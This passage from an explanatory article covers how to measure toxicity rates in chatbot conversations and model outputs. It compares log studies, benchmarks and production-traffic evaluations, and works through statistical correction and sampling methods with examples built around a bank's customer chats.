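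Zeng, Hasan and He (2026), in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, reanalysed the 777,453 English conversations in the same collection to study users' behaviour. The share of conversations in which OpenAI's service flagged a user message as harassment or hate ranged from 0.5 percent for claude-1, an early Anthropic model, to 7.2 percent for fastchat-t5-3b, a small open model. For users' opening messages, which no reply could have provoked, the rate varied about fifteenfold between models even after they removed duplicates, compared with about sevenfold for later messages. The models' users therefore differed greatly before they received any reply.

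Zeng and colleagues can't tell whether hostile users preferred certain models or whether people wrote differently depending on the model, because the data don't record which conversations used a model the user had chosen. In either case, the models in the log received different prompts, so their toxicity rates can't be compared fairly. A benchmark avoids this problem by giving every model the same prompts.

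They also examined 223 messages that were flagged for harassment or hate but matched none of their patterns for hostility towards the assistant. Only 8 percent were aimed at the assistant, and most of the others asked it to write something toxic, such as a racist joke. They estimate that 0.9 percent of user messages mistreat the assistant, counting jailbreaks and sexual pressure as well as insults and threats. They warn that their rates come from people testing models on a public website and "should not be read as deployment-wide base rates".

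That warning applies to much of the research on real use. Luong and colleagues took their prompts from the same collection, and ToxicChat's prompts come from the Vicuna demonstration, which supplied part of that collection. These studies therefore draw on the same population, people who were trying out free chatbots in 2023. Their agreement is weak evidence about a bank's customers, who log in under their own names and mostly ask about their money.

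### How benchmark prompts compare with logged queries

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compared 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M with prompts from HarmBench and AdvBench, two benchmarks that test whether a model complies with harmful requests. Kaur measured the similarity of pairs of prompts by the words they share, with more weight on rarer words, and by a language model's numerical representations of their meaning. By both measures, the average similarity was about 0.18 to 0.19 between prompts within the benchmarks and about 0.06 between benchmark prompts and real queries.

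The low similarity partly reflects how varied real queries are. Two random queries, such as one about a Python error and one about a wedding speech, also have little in common. Kaur doesn't report the similarity between real queries, which would show how much of the gap comes from this variety. The comparison does show that benchmark prompts are much more similar to each other than to a typical query. Measured by the distance between whole sets of prompts, however, the benchmarks were about as far from each other as from the real queries.

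Kaur points out that the logged queries represent ordinary use, so the benchmarks could still resemble real attacks, as their designers intend. The study also didn't include a toxicity prompt set, so its numerical result can't be assumed to hold for RealToxicityPrompts. However, the prompts in that set are half-sentences from web pages, which are hardly closer in form to what people ask chatbots than the benchmarks in the study are.

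The study's more general argument does apply to toxicity benchmarks. A toxicity rate on one set of prompts places no limit on the rate in another population unless there is some reason to think the two are related. For example, a model could pass every test about slurs and still be rude to people who ask the same question three times, which a benchmark without such conversations would not detect.

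### Tests that use production traffic

Companies that run chatbots can test new models on their own users' conversations. OpenAI does so in two ways, which produce very different numbers. For its main safety tests, called Production Benchmarks, it selects difficult conversations from real use. According to its documentation for GPT-5.6, OpenAI introduced these tests because models were doing too well on its earlier ones to measure further progress. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) notes that the company built them around cases that existing models did not handle well, and that error rates are "not representative of average production traffic".

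Scores on these tests are the share of responses that comply with OpenAI's policies. In August 2026, OpenAI published hate scores of 0.982 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.965 for GPT-5.6 Luna, while three earlier versions had 1.000. These scores would fit a test of only 57 prompts, with one failure for Sol and two for Luna. If so, the difference between the models is negligible. OpenAI also merged its separate hate and harassment tests into one with GPT-5.5 Instant, and it advises against comparing scores across system cards.

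OpenAI also tried to estimate how often GPT-5.4 Thinking would commit violations in ordinary use. According to the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), OpenAI took conversations that broadly represented recent traffic to the previous model, removed identifying details, and had the new model rewrite the last reply in each. An automatic system then labelled the new replies. OpenAI estimated that 99.9534 percent of outputs would comply with its harassment policy, so about 1 reply in 2,100 would violate it.

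This is about 75 times lower than GPT-5.6 Luna's 3.5 percent failure rate on the difficult hate prompts. Because the models and categories differ, the ratio only roughly indicates how much the choice of prompts matters, but it is large enough to show why a failure rate on difficult prompts cannot be used to forecast complaints.

The estimate avoids the largest problem with public benchmarks, because the source of the prompts is nearly the same as the target. OpenAI says it still has weaknesses, because traffic and the systems that process and label it change over time, and some of the context in which a model works is hard to reconstruct. The estimate also leaves out other safeguards that block bad replies, so OpenAI expects users to see fewer violations than estimated.

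The labelling system's errors matter a great deal at such low rates. If it wrongly flagged 0.03 percent of harmless replies, and OpenAI had not corrected for this, nearly two thirds of the estimated violations would be false alarms. The method also replaces only the final reply in each conversation, so the earlier replies still come from the old model. It therefore misses how conversations would change if the new model annoyed people more or less.

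OpenAI treats these estimates mainly as a check for large increases in bad behaviour. It reports that in earlier research the estimates could predict whether the true rate was about to rise very significantly, which is a more modest claim than saying they could predict the rate itself.

In the same system card, OpenAI uses a much cruder method to estimate how a model behaves in ordinary use. It tested for gender stereotypes with prompts that it considered ten times as difficult as normal traffic, then divided the result by ten. This assumes that the prompts are ten times as difficult for every model. The results on TET suggest that the factor differs between models, since moving from one prompt set to another doubled one model's toxicity score and multiplied another's by five.

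It can also be unclear what a published failure rate counts. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports that 4 of 328 prompts (1.2 percent) led to a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt, so this figure is a share of prompts, like toxicity probability, and the share of harmful responses is unknown. For one of the four prompts, about half of the sampled responses were judged more harmful than the refusal. In nine public documents from leading developers, Kaur found only one harm rate reported with the exact numbers of both failures and trials.

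## How to estimate a toxicity rate for a new setting

Suppose a bank wants to know what share of its customers' chat messages are toxic. It can run a scorer on the messages and correct the result using the scorer's error rates on someone else's labelled data, or it can pay people to label some of the messages. The first option costs almost nothing, but the bank can't check that those error rates apply to its own customers' messages without labelling some of them.

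### Correcting the flagged share

Anyone who knows a scorer's sensitivity and false positive rate can work back from the flagged share to prevalence:

prevalence = (flagged share − false positive rate) / (sensitivity − false positive rate)

This is called the Rogan–Gladen correction, which Rogan and Gladen proposed in 1978 for medical screening tests. It gives the right answer if both error rates are the same in the target as in the labelled data, as they are in a pure prevalence shift. In the earlier example, the forum scorer flagged 5.4 percent of support chat messages, and the correction recovers the true 0.5 percent. After a text shift, the same scorer flagged 8.3 percent. Correcting that figure with the forum's error rates gives 4.3 percent, nearly nine times the true prevalence.

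Small errors in the false positive rate can change the estimated prevalence a great deal. If a scorer with a sensitivity of 80 percent flags 6 percent of messages, the estimated prevalence is 1.3 percent if the false positive rate is 5 percent, and 5.1 percent if it is 2 percent. Sensitivity matters much less here. With the false positive rate at 5 percent, lowering sensitivity to 60 percent raises the estimate only from 1.3 to 1.8 percent.

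This problem gets worse as toxic texts become rarer. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026), Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues describe how Pinterest measures how often its users see content that breaks its rules. They calculate that at a prevalence of 0.1 percent, a false positive rate of 0.1 percent makes about half of all flags wrong. Pinterest normally reports the uncorrected figure and applies the correction once the false positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence.

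If the scorer flags a smaller share of texts than its false positive rate, the formula gives a negative prevalence, which researchers usually replace with zero. This happens in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which uses the correction to estimate how often two reviews of a scientific paper make similar points, with GPT-5.4 as the scorer. GPT-5.4 wrongly matched 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs, so any flagged share below 3.2 percent becomes zero. But 3 errors in 94 are compatible with a false positive rate from about 1 to 9 percent, so an estimate of zero may only mean that the true rate is too low for this scorer to measure.

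A confidence interval therefore has to include the uncertainty in the error rates. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give one based on this standard error:

standard error = √[F(1 − F)/n + (1 − P)² × f(1 − f)/m₀ + P² × s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s − f)

Here F is the flagged share among n scored texts, and P is the corrected prevalence. The false positive rate f is measured on m₀ labelled non-toxic texts, and the sensitivity s on m₁ labelled toxic ones. If a scorer flags 6 percent of 100,000 messages, with a false positive rate of 5 percent measured on 1,000 non-toxic texts and a sensitivity of 80 percent measured on 200 toxic texts, the 95 percent interval for P runs from 0 to about 3 percent after small-sample adjustments. Scoring ten million messages would barely narrow the interval, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the false positive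 rate. Estimating P to within half a percentage point would take roughly 16,000 labelled non-toxic texts.

The estimate also becomes unreliable when sensitivity is only slightly higher than the false positive rate, because the denominator is then small and dividing by it magnifies every error. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that this is especially dangerous when researchers measure a scorer's error rates on one model's outputs and reuse them for another's. On biology questions, one judge's sensitivity exceeded its false positive rate by 0.38 for one model's answers but by only 0.09 for the other's. Sharing error rates between the two models produced a confident estimate that the worse model was better.

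The same can happen with toxicity. In the earlier example, model A was more toxic, but the scorer flagged more of model B's outputs because B writes slang. Correcting both with the error rates for A's formal prose gives 2.0 percent for A and 4.8 percent for B. The order is still wrong, and the gap is wider than in the raw figures. Fiedler recommends measuring the difference between sensitivity and the false positive rate separately for each model. Using the same error rates for both models is defensible only if the two results are compatible, and even then the true error rates may differ.

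### Calibrate-Extrapolate

A threshold discards information, since a message that scores 0.71 and one that scores 0.99 both count as flagged. *Calibrate-Extrapolate* (Wu and Resnick, 2024) describes a way to use the full range of scores. Researchers score every text in a base dataset and have people label a sample. They use the labels to fit a calibration curve, which gives the probability that a text with a particular score is toxic. The curve and the distribution of scores together show how scores and labels are related in the base dataset.

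The researchers then score the target, without labelling any of it, and assume that part of this relationship has stayed the same. They have two options:

- They can assume a stable calibration curve, so that a score of 0.7 means the same probability of toxicity in both datasets. The estimate is then the average of these probabilities over the target's texts.
- They can assume that toxic texts have the same distribution of scores in both datasets, and that non-toxic texts do too. The estimate is then the mix of toxic and non-toxic texts that best reproduces the target's scores. This extends the Rogan–Gladen assumption from one threshold to the whole range of scores.

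The choice between assuming a stable calibration curve and assuming stable score distributions can matter more than anything else in the calculation. As an invented example, suppose 10 percent of texts in the base dataset have high scores. Half of those are toxic, as are 2 percent of the low-scoring texts, so prevalence is 6.8 percent. In the target, only 7 percent of texts have high scores. If the calibration curve is stable, the estimated prevalence there is 0.07 × 50 + 0.93 × 2 = 5.4 percent. If the score distributions are stable, it is 2.4 percent. In general, assuming a stable curve keeps the estimate close to the base dataset's prevalence, while assuming stable distributions exaggerates any change in the scores and can push the estimate to 0 or 100 percent.

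Wu and Resnick tested both options on simulated data, where they knew the true prevalence and what had stayed the same. The table gives the results in percent.

| What really stayed the same | Scorer | True prevalence | Estimate assuming stable distributions | Estimate assuming a stable curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score distributions | Strong | 60.0 | 60.2 | 52.6 |
| Score distributions | Weak | 60.0 | 60.5 | 23.9 |
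| Calibration curve | Strong | 59.7 | 63.1 | 58.2 |
| Calibration curve | Weak | 33.4 | 98.0 | 33.3 |

Even the weak scorer gave accurate estimates when the assumption was right, but a wrong assumption put the strong scorer off by a few percentage points and made the weak scorer's estimates useless. These prevalences are far higher than most toxicity rates, and an error of a few percentage points would be serious for a bank where 1 percent of messages are toxic.

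They then used the method to estimate how many comments on news stories were toxic in each week of 2022. Their base dataset was comments from August 2021, and they used Perspective as the scorer. For each platform, crowdworkers labelled about 1,150 comments, with five people judging each comment and the majority deciding its label. Overall, they estimated that 12.93 percent of comments were toxic on YouTube, 9.39 percent on Twitter and 7.75 percent on Reddit. They took equal numbers of comments about each story from every platform, so these figures can be used to compare how people discussed the same news, but they are not rates for the platforms as a whole.

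Sampling error was small, but the two assumptions gave different results. In late 2022, Twitter was less toxic than Reddit if the score distributions were stable, but more toxic if the calibration curves were stable. For a company that wanted to advertise on the less toxic platform, the choice would have depended on which assumption it made.

Wu and Resnick say that assuming stable distributions makes sense when the label comes before the text. For example, a product reviewer has usually decided whether to recommend the product before writing the review. Assuming a stable curve makes more sense when readers decide on the label after seeing the text, as they do with toxicity. An unplanned test also gave some support for a stable curve. In May 2022, Perspective began giving many comments much lower scores, and Wu and Resnick fitted new curves for the new version using the comments they had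 already labelled. The estimates that assumed a stable curve hardly changed, while those that assumed stable distributions fell sharply, even though the true toxicity rate had probably not dropped so suddenly.

This evidence is weaker than it looks because assuming a stable curve makes every change appear smaller, including real ones. If a scorer were no better than guessing, for example, its curve would be flat and the estimate would always equal the base dataset's prevalence.

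The curve can also change between settings even if each text would keep the same label. For example, most messages that score 0.6 might be real insults on a hobby forum but harmless requests in a support chat. The three platforms had somewhat different curves even for comments on the same news stories, so the bank should be wary of using a curve from a forum. The method is better suited to tracking one platform over time, with an occasional new labelled sample to check what has stayed stable. For a single estimate, Wu and Resnick consider a scorer useful mainly for deciding which texts people should label.

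### Labelling the target's own messages

If people label a random sample of the bank's messages, the estimate doesn't depend on the scorer, but the sample has to be large when toxic messages are rare. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) calculated how many labels it takes to estimate prevalence to within 20 percent of its value, for instance between 0.8 and 1.2 percent when the true rate is 1 percent, in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*. The costs in the table are based on the 52 cents per tweet that Rahman and colleagues paid for three labels.

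| Prevalence | Texts to label | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 865 | About $450 |
| 1% | 9,508 | About $4,900 |
| 0.1% | 95,941 | About $50,000 |

Real rates are often near the bottom of this table. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) reports that 0.29 percent of tweets were hateful in pooled random samples from several languages. Estimating a rate that low to the same precision would take about 33,000 labels.

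A scorer can reduce the number of messages people need to label. The bank scores all its messages, divides them into bands by score, and has people label a random sample from each band, sampling the high-scoring bands more heavily. It then estimates the overall toxicity rate by weighting the toxic share of each band's sample by that band's share of all messages. The scorer affects only which messages people read, so a bad scorer makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

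Here is an invented example, in which the bank has a million messages and pays for 3,000 labels.

| Score | Share of all messages | Labelled | Toxic | Toxic share | Contribution to prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | 95% | 2,000 | 2 | 0.1% | 0.095 points |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 4% | 600 | 30 | 5% | 0.2 points |
| Above 0.7 | 1% | 400 | 160 | 40% | 0.4 points |

The contributions add up to a prevalence of 0.70 percent. The variance of the estimate is

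sum over bands of (share of messages)² × toxic share × (1 − toxic share) / number labelled

This gives a standard error of 0.08 percentage points and a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.54 to 0.85 percent. A random sample would need about 10,800 labels to be as precise.

The estimate is weakest in the lowest band, which covers 95 percent of the traffic but has only two toxic messages in the sample. The standard formula is unreliable with such small counts. Wilson intervals handle them better, and combining them gives a range of about 0.59 to 0.96 percent for the overall rate. A bank that skipped the lowest band to save money would miss all the toxic messages in it and could not tell how many there were.

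The savings in this example are large because the scorer puts most of the toxic messages into the top 5 percent. Real savings may be smaller. In simulations on Civil Comments, Wei and colleagues needed up to 50 percent fewer labels than with random sampling. They also estimated how common personal attacks were in six Reddit communities, where the method would save between 15 and 42 percent of the labels. They recommend using bands with equal numbers of texts and labelling a small pilot sample from each to find where further labels would help most.

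Pinterest uses a similar method without bands. According to Dobi and colleagues, it samples each item with a probability based on its number of views and a model's risk score, then reweights the results to correct for the unequal probabilities. The resulting sample had 6 to 11 times the share of rule-breaking items found when sampling by views alone.

Sampling risky items too heavily can make the estimate less precise. In a simulation, sampling in proportion to views and the risk score narrowed the confidence interval by about 46 percent. When Dobi and colleagues raised the score to the fourth power, a fifth of the sampled items broke the rules, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as with the ordinary score. Low-scoring items were so rare in the sample that each one had a very large weight, and the estimate depended on a handful of them.

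### Prediction-powered inference

The bank can also label a random sample and use the scorer's results for all the other messages to improve the estimate. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, take the average score over all the unlabelled texts and add the average error found in the labelled ones:

estimate = average score of unlabelled texts + average of (label − score) in the labelled sample

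A label is 1 for toxic and 0 for non-toxic, and the score can be a number between 0 and 1 or simply whether the scorer flagged the text. The 95 percent confidence interval is

estimate ± 1.96 × √[variance of (label − score) / number labelled + variance of scores / number unlabelled]

Unlike Rogan–Gladen, this method does not divide by a difference that may be close to zero. It works with any scorer, as long as the labelled and unlabelled texts come from the same population.

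That condition means the bank can't substitute labels from elsewhere. On the forum in the earlier example, 10 percent of posts were toxic and the scorer flagged 12.5 percent, an overestimate of 2.5 points. Subtracting this from the 5.4 percent flagged in the support chat gives 2.9 percent, but the true rate is 0.5 percent. Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference is biased whenever prevalence differs between the labelled data and the target, even if the scorer's error rates are the same. Rogan–Gladen is the better method in that case.

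Prediction-powered inference can also give a less precise estimate than the labels alone. Suppose the bank labels 3,000 messages at random and finds 21 toxic ones. With a threshold of 0.3, the scorer flagged 18 of these and 138 harmless messages, or 156 in total. The average error is (21 − 156) / 3,000, or −4.5 points. The scorer flagged 5 percent of the million messages, and adding the average error gives an estimate of 0.5 percent, with an interval from 0 to 1.3 percent. The labels alone give 0.7 percent, with a narrower interval from 0.4 to 1.0 percent.

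The scorer makes the estimate less precise because it mislabelled 141 messages when only 21 were toxic, and the variation in its errors adds more noise than the extra data removes. With yes-or-no flags, the basic method helps only if the scorer mislabels fewer texts than there are toxic ones. At a prevalence of 0.7 percent, the scorer would have to be more than 99.3 percent accurate, which is the accuracy of a scorer that never flags anything.

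*PPI++* (2023) fixes this by giving the scorer less weight when it is inaccurate. The estimate becomes

estimate = toxic share in the labelled sample + λ × (average score of unlabelled texts − average score in the labelled sample)

Setting λ = 1 gives the original method, and setting λ = 0 uses only the labels. The researcher chooses the λ that gives the smallest variance (λ ≈ 0.11 for the bank). The next table compares the methods when each uses 3,000 labels.

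| Method | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Random labels only | 0.70% | 0.40 to 1.00% |
| Prediction-powered inference | 0.50% | 0 to 1.26% |
| *PPI++* | 0.68% | 0.39 to 0.96% |
| Labels weighted by score band | 0.70% | 0.54 to 0.85% |

The bank gains far more by using the scorer to choose which messages to label than by using it to adjust the estimate afterwards. *PPI++* would be more useful with calibrated scores than with simple flags, but the scorer would still have to separate toxic from harmless messages well.

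The Rogan–Gladen correction has the same difficulty when the bank pays for the labels itself. Lee and colleagues derive a condition under which the correction is more precise than counting toxic texts in a human-labelled sample of the same size. At a prevalence of 1 percent and a sensitivity of 80 percent, the false positive rate must be below about 0.5 percent. They also tested seven language models on judging which of two chatbot replies people preferred, and none met the condition on that task.

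### What zero toxic outputs show

A chatbot that gives no toxic replies to 1,000 test prompts may still have a toxicity rate above zero. If each reply has an independent chance p of being toxic, the chance of a clean result is (1 − p)^1,000. This falls to 5 percent when p is about 0.3 percent, so 0.3 percent is the 95 percent upper bound on the rate. For any large test, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same bound. Kaur, who traces the result to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, calculates that ruling out a rate of 1 percent takes 299 clean trials.

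Many real rates are too low for a test of this size to detect reliably. OpenAI estimated that about 1 in 2,100 of GPT-5.4 Thinking's replies would violate its harassment policy. A model with that rate would have a clean run of 1,000 trials about 62 percent of the time, and ruling the rate out would take about 6,300 trials. Clean results are even weaker evidence of improvement. Kaur calculates that a clean run of 520 prompts is 0.77 times as likely if the rate is 0.1 percent as if it is 0.05 percent, so it is little help in judging whether an update has halved the rate.

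The trials also have to be independent. A thousand replies could come from only 40 prompts, with 25 replies per prompt as in the original RealToxicityPrompts protocol. If the prompt alone decided whether a reply was toxic, the team would effectively have run 40 trials, and the upper bound would be 7.2 percent.

The bound also covers only toxic replies the scorer can detect. If the scorer catches 80 percent of them, the bound on the true rate rises from 0.3 to about 0.37 percent. If it catches only 2.7 percent, as Perspective did with users' messages in ToxicChat, the bound rises to about 11 percent.

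Finally, the bound applies only to the population the team sampled. If the team deliberately chose difficult prompts, a clean result is reassuring about those prompts, but it bounds the toxicity rate in ordinary traffic only if the team can reweight the results to match that traffic.

### Cost, privacy and the burden on annotators

At 52 cents per message, the bank's 3,000 labels would cost about $1,560. Dobi and colleagues report that labelling with language models cut Pinterest's costs by more than 90 percent and made daily estimates possible. But a language model also produces false positives, so Pinterest still has people check a random part of each sample.

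Human annotators make mistakes too. In one of Pinterest's tests, taking the majority view of three reviewers instead of relying on one lowered the false positive rate by 1.9 percentage points, so a single reviewer must have wrongly flagged at least 1.9 percent of the harmless items. Those items may well have been harder to judge than ordinary messages. But if the bank's annotators wrongly flagged just 0.1 percent of the harmless messages in the lowest band, that could account for both toxic messages found there. Getting a second opinion on every message marked toxic in that band would take little work and could change the estimate noticeably.

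Chat messages to a bank also contain names, account details and personal problems. The bank can remove identifying details before anyone reads the messages, but this may also remove context. Hartmann and colleagues describe the same conflict for any successor to Perspective, because knowing who is speaking, who is the target and what came before improves the labels but requires holding more personal data. Pinterest limits who can see its samples and how long it keeps them. The bank could do the same and publish only the counts for each band.

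Weighted sampling saves money partly by showing annotators more abuse. In the bank's example, annotators read 192 toxic messages. An equally precise random sample would need about 10,800 messages, but only about 75 of them would be toxic. Since the 400 labels in the top band contribute little to the uncertainty, the bank could label only 200 messages there and spare its annotators about 80 toxic ones. The confidence interval would widen by only about 5 percent.

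### What to report

Other people can reuse a toxicity rate only if they know how it came about. A report should state:

- the population behind the texts or prompts, with dates and languages
- how the researchers sampled it, with the weight, number of labels and number of toxic texts for each band
- the definition of toxicity, including the exact policy if the scorer was a language model
- for a model's outputs, the task, the instructions, the decoding settings and the number of outputs per prompt
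- the scorer's version, the date of the scoring and the threshold
- the scorer's sensitivity and false positive rate, and the texts on which the researchers measured them
- what they counted, such as messages, conversations, prompts or views
- a confidence interval, and whether it includes uncertainty in the scorer's error rates.

The counts for each band are especially useful to others. Suppose a second bank finds that 2 percent of its messages score above 0.7 and 4 percent score between 0.3 and 0.7. If messages in each band are as likely to be toxic as at the first bank, its prevalence is 0.94 × 0.1 + 0.04 × 5 + 0.02 × 40, or about 1.1 percent. It could test that assumption by labelling a few hundred messages from its top band, which contributes most of the estimate.
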